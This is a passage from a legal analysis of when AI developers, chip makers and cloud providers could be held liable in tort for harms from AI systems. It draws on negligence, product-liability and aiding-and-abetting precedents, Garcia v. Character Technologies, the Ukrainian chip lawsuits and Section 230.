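The provider could answer that the customer would have passed an identity check, or would have failed it and rented chips elsewhere. The first answer can be strong, as in the case of the break-in at Modal, which an identity check would not have prevented.

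Ramakrishnan thinks courts can be flexible about proof of causation when there is good evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain declined to turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen over five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor.

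A company's negligence can still be a legal cause of an injury that a criminal chose to inflict. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI companies and researchers make serious misuse harder to call unforeseeable. But judges have wide discretion, and may call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

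Proof of causation also depends on records, which can create a bad incentive. Ramakrishnan observes that victims can trace an attack more easily to a model the developer runs itself than to one it has released for anyone to download, so the causation rule can reward the riskier kind of release. Similarly, a cloud provider that keeps few logs leaves victims with less evidence. Keeping so few may make the provider look careless, but that would not supply the missing evidence of causation.

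### Money losses and Delta's lawsuit

Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. With some exceptions, strangers cannot recover for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to them or damage to their property.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it would have made while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that lost customers during a long gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no property damage.

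This rule could exclude much of the cost of an AI catastrophe. If an attack shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops might lose sales without any physical damage. The hospital's patients would have a much stronger claim than the shopkeepers, even if the shopkeepers' combined losses were far larger.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tests how far a technology supplier can rely on these limits. On 19 July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for the cost to affected companies. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and said it lost about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*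 (2026).

Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. Technology contracts usually cap what a supplier must pay, but courts often refuse to enforce such caps when the supplier was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike argued that the dispute belonged in contract law, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its case, including the gross-negligence claim.

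In that ruling, the court decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim. According to Computer Weekly, the case was still pending in January 2026. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help, which could affect how much Delta can recover.

Delta was also CrowdStrike's customer, whereas Moch had no such relationship with the water company. But a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, in June 2025, and they were appealing as of January 2026. The judge relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that blocks many state-law claims connected with airline services. That reasoning would not obviously protect a cloud provider from suits by hospital patients, but the patients would still face the *Strauss* problem.

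### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Many legal scholars want stricter rules for AI, so that victims need not prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of tort liability for the most advanced AI models, partly because it applies so broadly. Product liability, the rules for defective goods, generally requires a company to have sold or distributed something, so it would probably not cover a developer whose stored model is stolen or whose internal test goes wrong. Negligence can cover both, so it could apply to the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

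His other main argument is that strict liability might lead an AI developer to withhold useful abilities. The developer would have to pay for all the harm its model did, even though the model can help millions of people who pay little or nothing for it. Under negligence, a court can weigh the benefits against the risks.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that a negligence claim fails when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

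Both these tort law works concentrate on AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that tort law might usefully govern cloud providers and chip makers too, but they leave that discussion to future work. Ramakrishnan's point about coverage also applies to infrastructure companies, since renting out computing power is hard to describe as selling a product. His point about benefits could favour these companies even more than developers, because the same chips can run weather forecasts, drug research and payroll, and a judge may be reluctant to discourage their supply.

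Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is enough on its own. Lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating risks, because a written warning that nobody acted on is excellent evidence for a plaintiff. A cloud provider has the same reason to avoid monitoring its customers for dangerous activity. He therefore wants legislation that requires AI developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

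## How have courts treated suppliers whose products were used in mass violence?

No court appears to have decided whether a chip maker or cloud provider owes a duty to the victims of an AI catastrophe. The nearest American precedents concern fertiliser, aircraft and handguns, all lawful products that criminals used as weapons, and the suppliers won most of these cases. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued chip makers in Texas over missile and drone attacks, and their case is still open.

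### The fertiliser bombs

In February 1993, terrorists set off a van bomb in the garage under New York's World Trade Center, killing six people. They had made the explosive from fertiliser ingredients. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the complex, sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that the companies should have used additives to make their products harder to turn into bombs.

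A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). It held that the makers had no duty to stop criminals from misusing raw materials that were not dangerous in themselves, since the terrorists had to alter and combine them to make a bomb. The court also found that the attack was not foreseeable, because the Port Authority could cite only one accidental explosion about fifty years earlier, one bombing in the United States nearly thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. Finally, it held that the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation between the makers and the attack.

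Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, alleged that ICI Explosives had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser. They said it passed through a distributor to a farm co-operative in Kansas, where the bombers bought 4,000 pounds of it.

The plaintiffs in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) also lost, even though they traced the product to the shop that sold it. The appeals court did not think ICI's conduct had created a high enough risk of crime, because very few people could obtain the other ingredients, mix them properly and detonate the result.

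Both rulings depended partly on how unusual such attacks were. This reasoning is hardest on victims of the first catastrophe of its kind, who can't cite an earlier one. The *Gaines-Tabb* court also relied on the scarcity of bomb-making skill. That argument would be much weaker if an AI model could guide an untrained person through building a weapon.

In 2007 Congress passed a law directing the Department of Homeland Security to require buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate to register. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not finalised them a decade later.

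### The September 11 attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, injured people and bereaved families sued the airlines, the companies that screened passengers, and Boeing. The airlines accepted that they owed a duty to passengers and crew but denied owing one to people on the ground.

In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and security companies. He thought the airlines could foresee that hijackers might crash a plane and kill people on the ground, even though terrorists had not previously flown airliners into buildings. The airlines and security companies also controlled who boarded, so they were in the best position to prevent a hijacking. Congress had capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover, which weakened the usual objection that a duty to so many people would create ruinous liability.

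The claim against Boeing was different because Boeing had sold the aircraft years before and had not screened passengers. The plaintiffs said it had designed cockpit doors that were too easy to break through. Hellerstein let this claim continue as well, because it was foreseeable that a hijacker would force his way through a weak door into the cockpit.

The judge ruled only on whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could support a claim. Nearly all the cases settled, and no jury decided whether any of these companies had been careless.

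### Guns and negligent distribution

*Hamilton v. Beretta* involved a clearly foreseeable hazard. Relatives of people killed with handguns, along with one survivor and his mother, sued dozens of gun manufacturers, alleging that they had supervised their distributors and dealers so poorly that guns flowed into an illegal market. A federal jury in Brooklyn found 15 manufacturers negligent and awarded about $4 million against three of them.

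The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law recognised such a duty. In 2001 the New York court answered that, on this evidence, state law did not. A gun typically passed through a licensed distributor, a dealer and at least one buyer before reaching a criminal, so the manufacturers were too far from the crime to have much chance of preventing it. The plaintiffs also had not shown how much careless distribution had added to the danger from guns in general. The court worried that, without such proof, manufacturers could owe a duty to every victim of gun crime.

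Because investigators had recovered only one of the guns, the plaintiffs wanted each manufacturer to pay according to its share of the handgun market. The court refused that as well.

The court left open the possibility that a manufacturer might be liable for continuing to sell to a particular distributor that it knew, or had reason to know, was supplying criminals. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products, but chip makers have no comparable protection.

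### The Ukrainian suits against chip makers

On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. Reform Austin reported about 20 plaintiffs, including the families of 14 people killed, and said each suit sought more than $1 million. The suits concern five attacks between 2023 and 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lawsuits say Intel and AMD turned blind eye to Russia's missile use* (2025). One attack involved Iranian-made drones, and others reportedly involved Russian cruise and ballistic missiles. The lead case concerns a July 2024 strike on a children's hospital in Kyiv.

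The plaintiffs say the chips reached Russia through distributors and other intermediaries, and do not accuse the companies of selling there directly. They say the companies ignored years of warnings. *US chip companies are being sued for allegedly powering Russian drones* (Desmarais, 2025) gives one example, a 2023 study that identified 174 foreign components in Russian military drones and attributed 36 of them to Texas Instruments and to Xilinx, a chip brand that AMD owns. The plaintiffs also say the companies kept supplying distributors with publicly known links to sanctioned buyers.

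*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD had been slow to detect sales to suspicious buyers and still had significant gaps in their export compliance. Mikal Watts, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that the companies relied on buyers checking a box to promise they would not ship to Russia.

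Intel responded that it stopped all shipments to customers in Russia and Belarus after the war began, and that it requires its distributors to follow the same export laws it does.

The plaintiffs rely on a version of negligent entrustment, arguing that Texas law forbids companies to entrust dangerous products "to a known violent actor" (quoted in Curriden, *Lawsuits: Texas Companies Illegally Supplied Technology to Russia*, 2025). Russia may fit that description, but the companies sold to distributors. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the distributors were unfit to receive the chips, or persuade the court to consider the final user instead. They also want the court to order measures against future diversion (Hoodline, *Dallas Lawsuits Claim Texas Chip Titans Fed Tech Into Russian Missiles*, 2025).

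Within hours of the filing, the companies moved to transfer the suits to federal court, where they became a single case before Judge Sidney Fitzwater. The plaintiffs first asked to return to state court but dropped the request in February 2026. Watts said they had learned that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices broke export law. He would not discuss the evidence (Curriden, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*, 2026).

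### The July ruling on federal preemption

The companies' broadest defence was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. They argued that export control is a federal matter tied to foreign policy, and that private parties must not use Texas negligence law to enforce it. The plaintiffs replied that the Export Control Reform Act, the main federal statute on exports, expressly does not limit other judicial remedies. *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026) sets out both sides' briefs.

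On 1 July 2026, Fitzwater ruled for the plaintiffs on this point, according to *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation* (Curriden, 2026). The Supreme Court had recently taken a similar position in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Court reversed lower-court rulings that federal law preempted negligence claims against the contractor (Alexander, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Preemption*).

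Fitzwater's ruling does not bind other courts. But if they agree with him, a chip maker could not block every negligence claim over diverted chips just by citing federal export controls.

Such a suit can also fail because it would require a court to judge foreign policy. Families sued Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, over bulldozers that the Israeli military used to demolish homes. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because the United States had financed the bulldozers, so judging the sale would have meant judging a political decision. Russia's purchases are easier for a court to examine, since the United States government was trying to prevent them.

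### The July ruling on causation

The plaintiffs still lost in July because Fitzwater held in the same decision that they had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries. They needed to allege facts showing that the conduct was a substantial factor in the attacks and that the harm would not have happened without it.

The companies had pointed to two gaps in the plaintiffs' case. The first concerned which chips were in the particular weapons that hit the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs say investigators found the companies' parts in the remains of the weapons. The companies say that the suits do not identify the parts in each weapon, and that the plaintiffs acknowledge that many manufacturers' chips turn up in Russian munitions.

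The second gap concerned how the chips reached Russia. At a hearing in May, a lawyer for Texas Instruments said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips "got there through misconduct" (Curriden, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, 2026). Russia could legally buy many of these parts before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2022, so finding a chip in a missile does not prove that anyone broke the rules.

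Manufacturing dates could help with this. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. If the small outlet's report is right, Russia cannot have bought those chips before the restrictions. But a date would not show which sale let the chips reach Russia, or whether the manufacturer could have detected it.

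Brewer (2026) reports in the Law360 article *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says* that Fitzwater allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their claims. In August, the companies asked him to dismiss the new version too, arguing that it had not fixed the old defects.

According to Brewer (2026), the judge asked at a hearing on 6 November what duty exists under Texas law, and was hesitant to accept that the companies had to keep their components out of Russian missiles. The question of duty is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs than tracing chips, because better evidence about a missile would not create a duty. In May the judge had asked how anyone could know what ordinary care required. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered "expert testimony and common sense", and pointed to federal export rules under which sellers should know their customers and look for warning signs.

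News coverage from late November reported no ruling on the rewritten claims. The companies also argue some claims were filed after Texas's two-year deadline. The plaintiffs reply that the war suspends the deadline and that the companies concealed what they knew until September 2024.

### A seller that stays connected to its product

Another Ukrainian lawsuit concerns a product that the seller can allegedly still access after the sale. TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* reported in August 2026 that civilians and bereaved families had sued Ubiquiti, a networking company, in federal court in Manhattan. The plaintiffs say that Russian forces use Ubiquiti's long-range wireless links to coordinate drone attacks on civilians.

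According to Legal 500's *Corporate Human Rights Liability In U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the devices report back to Ubiquiti, so the company could tell that some were operating in Russia and occupied Ukraine. They say it kept sending those devices software updates for years after the invasion. They also say it could have cut off unauthorised military users, and cite as proof the deactivation of Russian terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

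The complaint does not connect any particular device to a particular attack, so it may fail for the same reason as the first version of the Texas suit. But the plaintiffs accuse Ubiquiti of more than a careless sale, since they say it kept supporting devices it could have shut off.

### What separates these cases

| Case | Had anything similar happened before? | Could the company intervene after supplying the product? | Could the plaintiffs trace the product? | Result |
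|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center fertiliser | Rarely | No | Alleged | Dismissed |
| Oklahoma City fertiliser | Rarely | No | Alleged, down to the shop | Dismissed |
| September 11, airlines and screeners | Many hijackings | Yes, at boarding | Yes | Allowed to continue |
| September 11, Boeing | Many hijackings | Not on the day | Yes | Allowed to continue |
| Handguns | Constantly | Only through distributors | One gun recovered | No duty |
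| Ukrainian suits in Texas | Yes, on the plaintiffs' account | Only through distributors | Disputed | Dismissed, new claims pending |

Courts did not hold gun suppliers liable just because the violence was foreseeable, or hold a supplier liable to victims of the Oklahoma City bombing just because its product was traced to the attack. The plaintiffs who succeeded had sued companies that controlled access to the aircraft or designed the barrier meant to protect the cockpit.

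The hospital attack from the discussion of negligence could involve either a chip maker or a cloud provider. In the first version, a chip maker sells AI chips to a reseller in Southeast Asia, which passes them to a prohibited buyer, and an AI system running on those chips shuts down the hospital's equipment. In the second, the attacker runs the system on machines rented by the hour from a cloud provider.

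**Foreseeability** depends on how broadly a court describes the risk, as Legal 500 notes about the Ubiquiti case. Chip makers can easily foresee that resellers will divert chips, because investigators have documented the smuggling routes. It is less clear whether they can foresee an attack on a hospital. In the September 11 case, the plaintiffs did not have to show that anyone had predicted the exact plot, and a similar approach would help the hospital's patients.

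Cloud providers know that hackers use rented machines, and the Hugging Face break-in made it harder to call an attack by AI agents unforeseeable. Courts could still find general warnings about AI insufficient, as they did general statistics about gun crime. A credible report about one customer would count for much more, as knowledge of a particular corrupt distributor might have in *Hamilton*.

Every case involved an intervening crime, so that alone cannot explain the different results. It defeated the fertiliser claims but not the September 11 claims, because the purpose of passenger screening and a strong cockpit door was to stop hijackers. By the same logic, a cloud provider that promises to keep intruders out of its systems could not easily blame the intruder when its security fails.

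The chip maker's job is to supply working chips, so it seems more like the fertiliser companies. The Ukrainian plaintiffs' best answer is that export rules made screening buyers part of that job. But those rules mainly protect national security and foreign policy interests, and a judge may doubt that they create a duty to individual victims.

The two versions differ most in **control at the time of harm**. The chip maker has usually lost control of its chips by then. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would support only part of the argument that plaintiffs are making against Ubiquiti, since it could show that Nvidia knew where a chip was but not that Nvidia could have switched it off. If courts accept the Ubiquiti theory, chip makers may become less willing to collect such information.

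The cloud provider can still end the attack, so it is more like an airline at the boarding gate than a fertiliser maker. But airport staff could inspect every passenger's bag, while a provider does not normally see its customers' code or data. The comparison therefore supports a duty to act on credible warnings much better than a duty to discover every dangerous customer.

**Traceability** could help either the patients or the chip maker. An attack over the internet leaves no wreckage to examine, and the chips may be in a data centre abroad. But Nvidia's dominance could make it easier to guess who designed the chips than who made the parts in a missile, which come from many companies. The digital certificates in Nvidia's data centre chips would also help, if investigators could reach the machines. The patients would still have to show that these chips reached the attacker because the chip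 maker was careless.

If the attacker rented machines, network addresses and billing records may connect the attack to an account, if the company kept them. The provider can argue that a customer it rejected would have rented elsewhere. This defence is fairly strong if the provider's mistake was accepting the customer, but weaker if it ignored a warning during the attack, since cutting off the machines might have given the hospital time to protect its patients.

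## When is an infrastructure company liable for a customer's AI system?

People harmed by an AI system can sue the company that supplied its chips or computing power without relying on ordinary negligence. They can argue that the company supplied part of a defective product, or that it knowingly helped the AI developer do wrong. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose child had died pursue both claims against Google, which had supplied cloud services to the developer of a chatbot app.

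### When a component supplier is liable

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that their defective goods cause. In most American states, victims can win without proving that the company was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. Strict liability for blasting with dynamite doesn't require a defect.

A company that makes only one component does not automatically answer for the whole product. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, it is liable in two situations:

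- The component itself was defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially took part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate drug doses. If a faulty chip makes an arithmetic error and a patient receives a fatal dose, the chip maker could be liable under the first rule. If the chips work correctly but the developer trained the model badly, neither rule applies to the chip maker. The second rule might apply if the chip maker's engineers removed a safety check while helping redesign the dosing system to run faster on their chips.

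Ordinary collaboration with a customer is not enough to make a supplier liable for the customer's product. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but a federal court in Florida held that it had not substantially taken part in integrating them into the car. The court noted that most components are designed to work inside a finished product. A chip maker that adjusts its chips for a large customer could likewise argue that it did not substantially take part in integrating them into the customer's system.

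Cloud providers can also argue that they supply a service, which product liability does not normally cover. But the Florida Supreme Court has extended strict liability to companies that lease out defective products commercially, and a victim could argue that this includes cloud providers because they lease chips by the hour. The victim would still have to show a defect in the chips or their integration.

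*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes using component law to divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Courts would consider which company had the relevant expertise, at what stage a safety measure would have been most efficient, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each company took part in the harmful outcome. These factors usually favour a company that supplies only chips or machines much more than one that also supplies the model.

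### Google's role in Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

According to Judge Anne Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Garcia alleged that the company's founders had invented and first built Character.AI's underlying model at Google. Garcia also alleged that the founders had worked there on a language model called LaMDA, that Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders left that November to start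 Character Technologies.

In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services. These included GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI work, and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan the lender can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired its founders.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google still faced claims for product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, among others. (Garcia had dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.)

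Conway held that the component claim would fail if Character.AI had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The component was therefore Google's model technology, and the alleged defect was the chatbots' human manner, which could lead a child to believe they were real.

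The cloud services helped Garcia show that Google had taken part in the integration. She alleged that the services were necessary to build and maintain the app, and that the app would not have been a product without Google's chips. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim.

A company that had only rented out the same chips would have been in a stronger position, because it would have had no model in the app and nobody alleged that the chips affected the chatbots' manner. Conway's reasoning also seems generous to Garcia on this point, since a company can supply the computing power to run a model without helping to design the product that uses it.

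Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling suggests anyone who offers a language model for use in other companies' products could be strictly liable for the harm those products cause. That would affect cloud providers that offer ready-made models as well as computing hardware.

### Knowingly helping someone do wrong

The second route, aiding and abetting, requires more than a connection to the harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It arose from a 2017 attack, carried out for the Islamic State (ISIS), that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism statute, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms.

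The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman who had kept the books for her partner's burglary business had to pay damages for a killing he committed during a burglary. A victim must show that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in wrongful activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Courts consider six factors when deciding whether the assistance was substantial. The table shows how they apply to the two cases.

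| Factor | Social media companies and ISIS | Google and Character.AI, as Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| What wrong did the defendant assist? | A terrorist attack | Distribution of a defective app |
| How much help did it give? | The same service that billions of people used | Chips and cloud services that the app could not do without |
| Was it present at the time? | No alleged use of the platforms to plan the attack | It was supplying the app's computing power |
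| What was its relationship with the wrongdoer? | Distant, as with most users | Former employer, cloud partner and later licensee |
| What was its state of mind? | It knew that ISIS used the platforms, but was not trying to help the attack | It knew from its own research that the model was dangerous |
| How long did the help last? | Several years | From May 2023 |

The Court weighed the factors together to decide whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack, and it ruled unanimously against the family. More knowledge can make up for less assistance, and vice versa, but a company that merely failed to act is liable only on a strong showing of both.

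Most usefully for cloud providers, the Court said that the family had identified no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering that those customers were using the service illegally. It added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not have amounted to knowing and substantial assistance in the attack.

If the provider in the hospital example had ignored a credible report about its customer, it would quote this passage. The patients' families could reply that the Court was interpreting a terrorism statute, and that state courts decide what duties exist in negligence. Negligence doesn't require knowing participation, so an ignored warning helps a plaintiff much more in a negligence claim than in a claim for aiding and abetting.

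### Does the *Garcia* ruling conflict with *Taamneh*?

Under the Florida cases that Conway applied, a company is liable only if it actually knew about the wrong. It is not enough that the company carelessly failed to find out or ignored warning signs. Conway contrasted banks that had overlooked odd activity in a customer's account with Wells Fargo, whose investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly found something unusual. An appeals court had held that the investigation could show actual knowledge.

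Conway treated Google more like Wells Fargo because Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models. This gives a cloud provider another reason not to investigate a suspicious customer, since what it learns could be used to hold it liable.

Google's alleged knowledge thus came from developing a model, not from renting out machines. For the assistance part of the claim, however, Conway relied heavily on Google's cloud services. She distinguished them from Twitter's services because Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to the company's needs.

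In a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal, the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argued that *Taamneh* requires intentional participation in the specific wrongful act. In their view, the "fitting" meant only that Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. They warned that if this was enough, Microsoft, Oracle, the network company Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe could face lawsuits over what their customers built.

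According to the order, Garcia argued that this was more than an ordinary customer relationship. She emphasised how much help Google had given, for how long, and how close the two companies were. She also argued that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

The trade groups have the better argument about the cloud services. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of on whether the companies had culpably joined in the attack. Garcia's point that the app depended on Google's chips has the same weakness, since every AI product depends on some company's chips.

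But their brief does not discuss the strongest part of Garcia's case, which is what Google allegedly knew about the model. A company that judges a model too risky to release, and then helps its former employees run a similar one, is in a different position from a company that knows only a customer's name and payment details. Whether Google was a culpable participant would have depended on evidence the court never heard.

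### How the case ended

Conway refused the immediate appeal in July 2025. She reasoned that the case would go forward even if Google and Character Technologies won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and to settle four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*). The judge dismissed the case, so no jury or appeals court considered Google's liability.

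The ruling is weak precedent. Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. Google could later have shown, for instance, that the developers had fixed the problems its employees identified in 2021, or that Character Technologies received the same cloud services as other customers. Goldman thinks either could have changed the result. Another judge would also be free to rule differently on the same facts.

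The ruling still matters to cloud providers because plaintiffs can cite it to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. A company that reaches the next stage must hand over internal documents and often has good reason to settle. Victims will also keep looking for defendants with money. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. For a future plaintiff in Garcia's position, the infrastructure company might be the only defendant able to pay.

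### Later Supreme Court rulings on suppliers

Since Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court has sided with suppliers three times. In the first case, decided two weeks after that ruling, Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Mexico needed that theory to get around a 2005 law that protects gun companies from most lawsuits. The Court unanimously found the allegations insufficient (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

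Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice to an independent retailer's lawbreaking just by failing to make the retailer obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025)). A chip maker could make the same argument about resellers who divert its chips to prohibited buyers.

The Court contrasted the gun makers with the drug supplier in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). According to the case-law site Casemine, that company had used discounts and high-pressure sales to encourage a doctor to buy massive quantities of narcotics illegally. By this comparison, a chip maker would face a greater risk of liability if it courted a reseller it knew to be smuggling and offered it bulk discounts.

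*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, is closer to cloud computing. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers they accused of piracy, but the Supreme Court reversed it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is not liable merely because it knew about piracy and did too little to stop it, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). The provider must have intended customers to use its service for infringement, which copyright owners can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

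General-purpose computing power would easily pass that test, because most of its uses are lawful. But the test comes from copyright law, and a court hearing an injury claim need not adopt it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, also found the test too narrow. She agreed that Cox should win but argued for keeping other forms of liability for helping infringers, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

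A supplier that custom-builds a system should be easier to sue under either approach. In *Cisco v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco had worked closely with the Chinese government on a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture them. Cisco denied customising products for repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

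The Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026, but not because it found such help too slight. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority held that courts cannot create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. They also held that a separate law on torture does not cover aiding and abetting. The decision closes one route into American courts for foreign victims of an AI catastrophe, but it does not prevent ordinary claims under state law, such as those the Ukrainian civilians are pursuing in Texas.

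### Would Section 230 protect a cloud host?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from many lawsuits over what other people post. A cloud host can use it only if all three of these conditions are met:

1. **The company runs an "interactive computer service".** The definition includes systems that let multiple users reach a computer server, so most cloud hosts probably qualify.
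2. **Someone else provided the information.** A host can say that its customer, or the customer's model, produced the harmful output. This is harder if the host supplied the model itself, because it may then have helped to create that output.
3. **The claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker.** A suit over a defamatory web page clearly does. A suit over machines that shut down a hospital's equipment may not.

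The third condition is the hardest for a host to meet. The provider in the hospital example could argue that its customer's commands are information, and that closing an account is the kind of decision publishers make. The families would answer that they are suing over the supply of computing power to an attacker, and that nobody published anything.

Plaintiffs could point to *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The court held that the claim concerned the app's design, not Snap's role as a publisher. The argument would be weaker if the harm came from words, as it did with Character.AI.

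The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled these questions. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, it reviewed a decision that Section 230 barred most of a family's claims over ISIS videos on YouTube. Crowell's *SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google, and Others Aided and Abetted* explains that the Court declined to address Section 230 because the claims appeared to fail under *Taamneh* anyway. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230. The statute has no effect on intellectual property claims, so it could not have determined the outcome of *Cox*.

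### The European Union's new product rules

European law treats software as a product much more readily. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will make compensation easier to get for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims will sue under the national laws that member states use to implement the directive.

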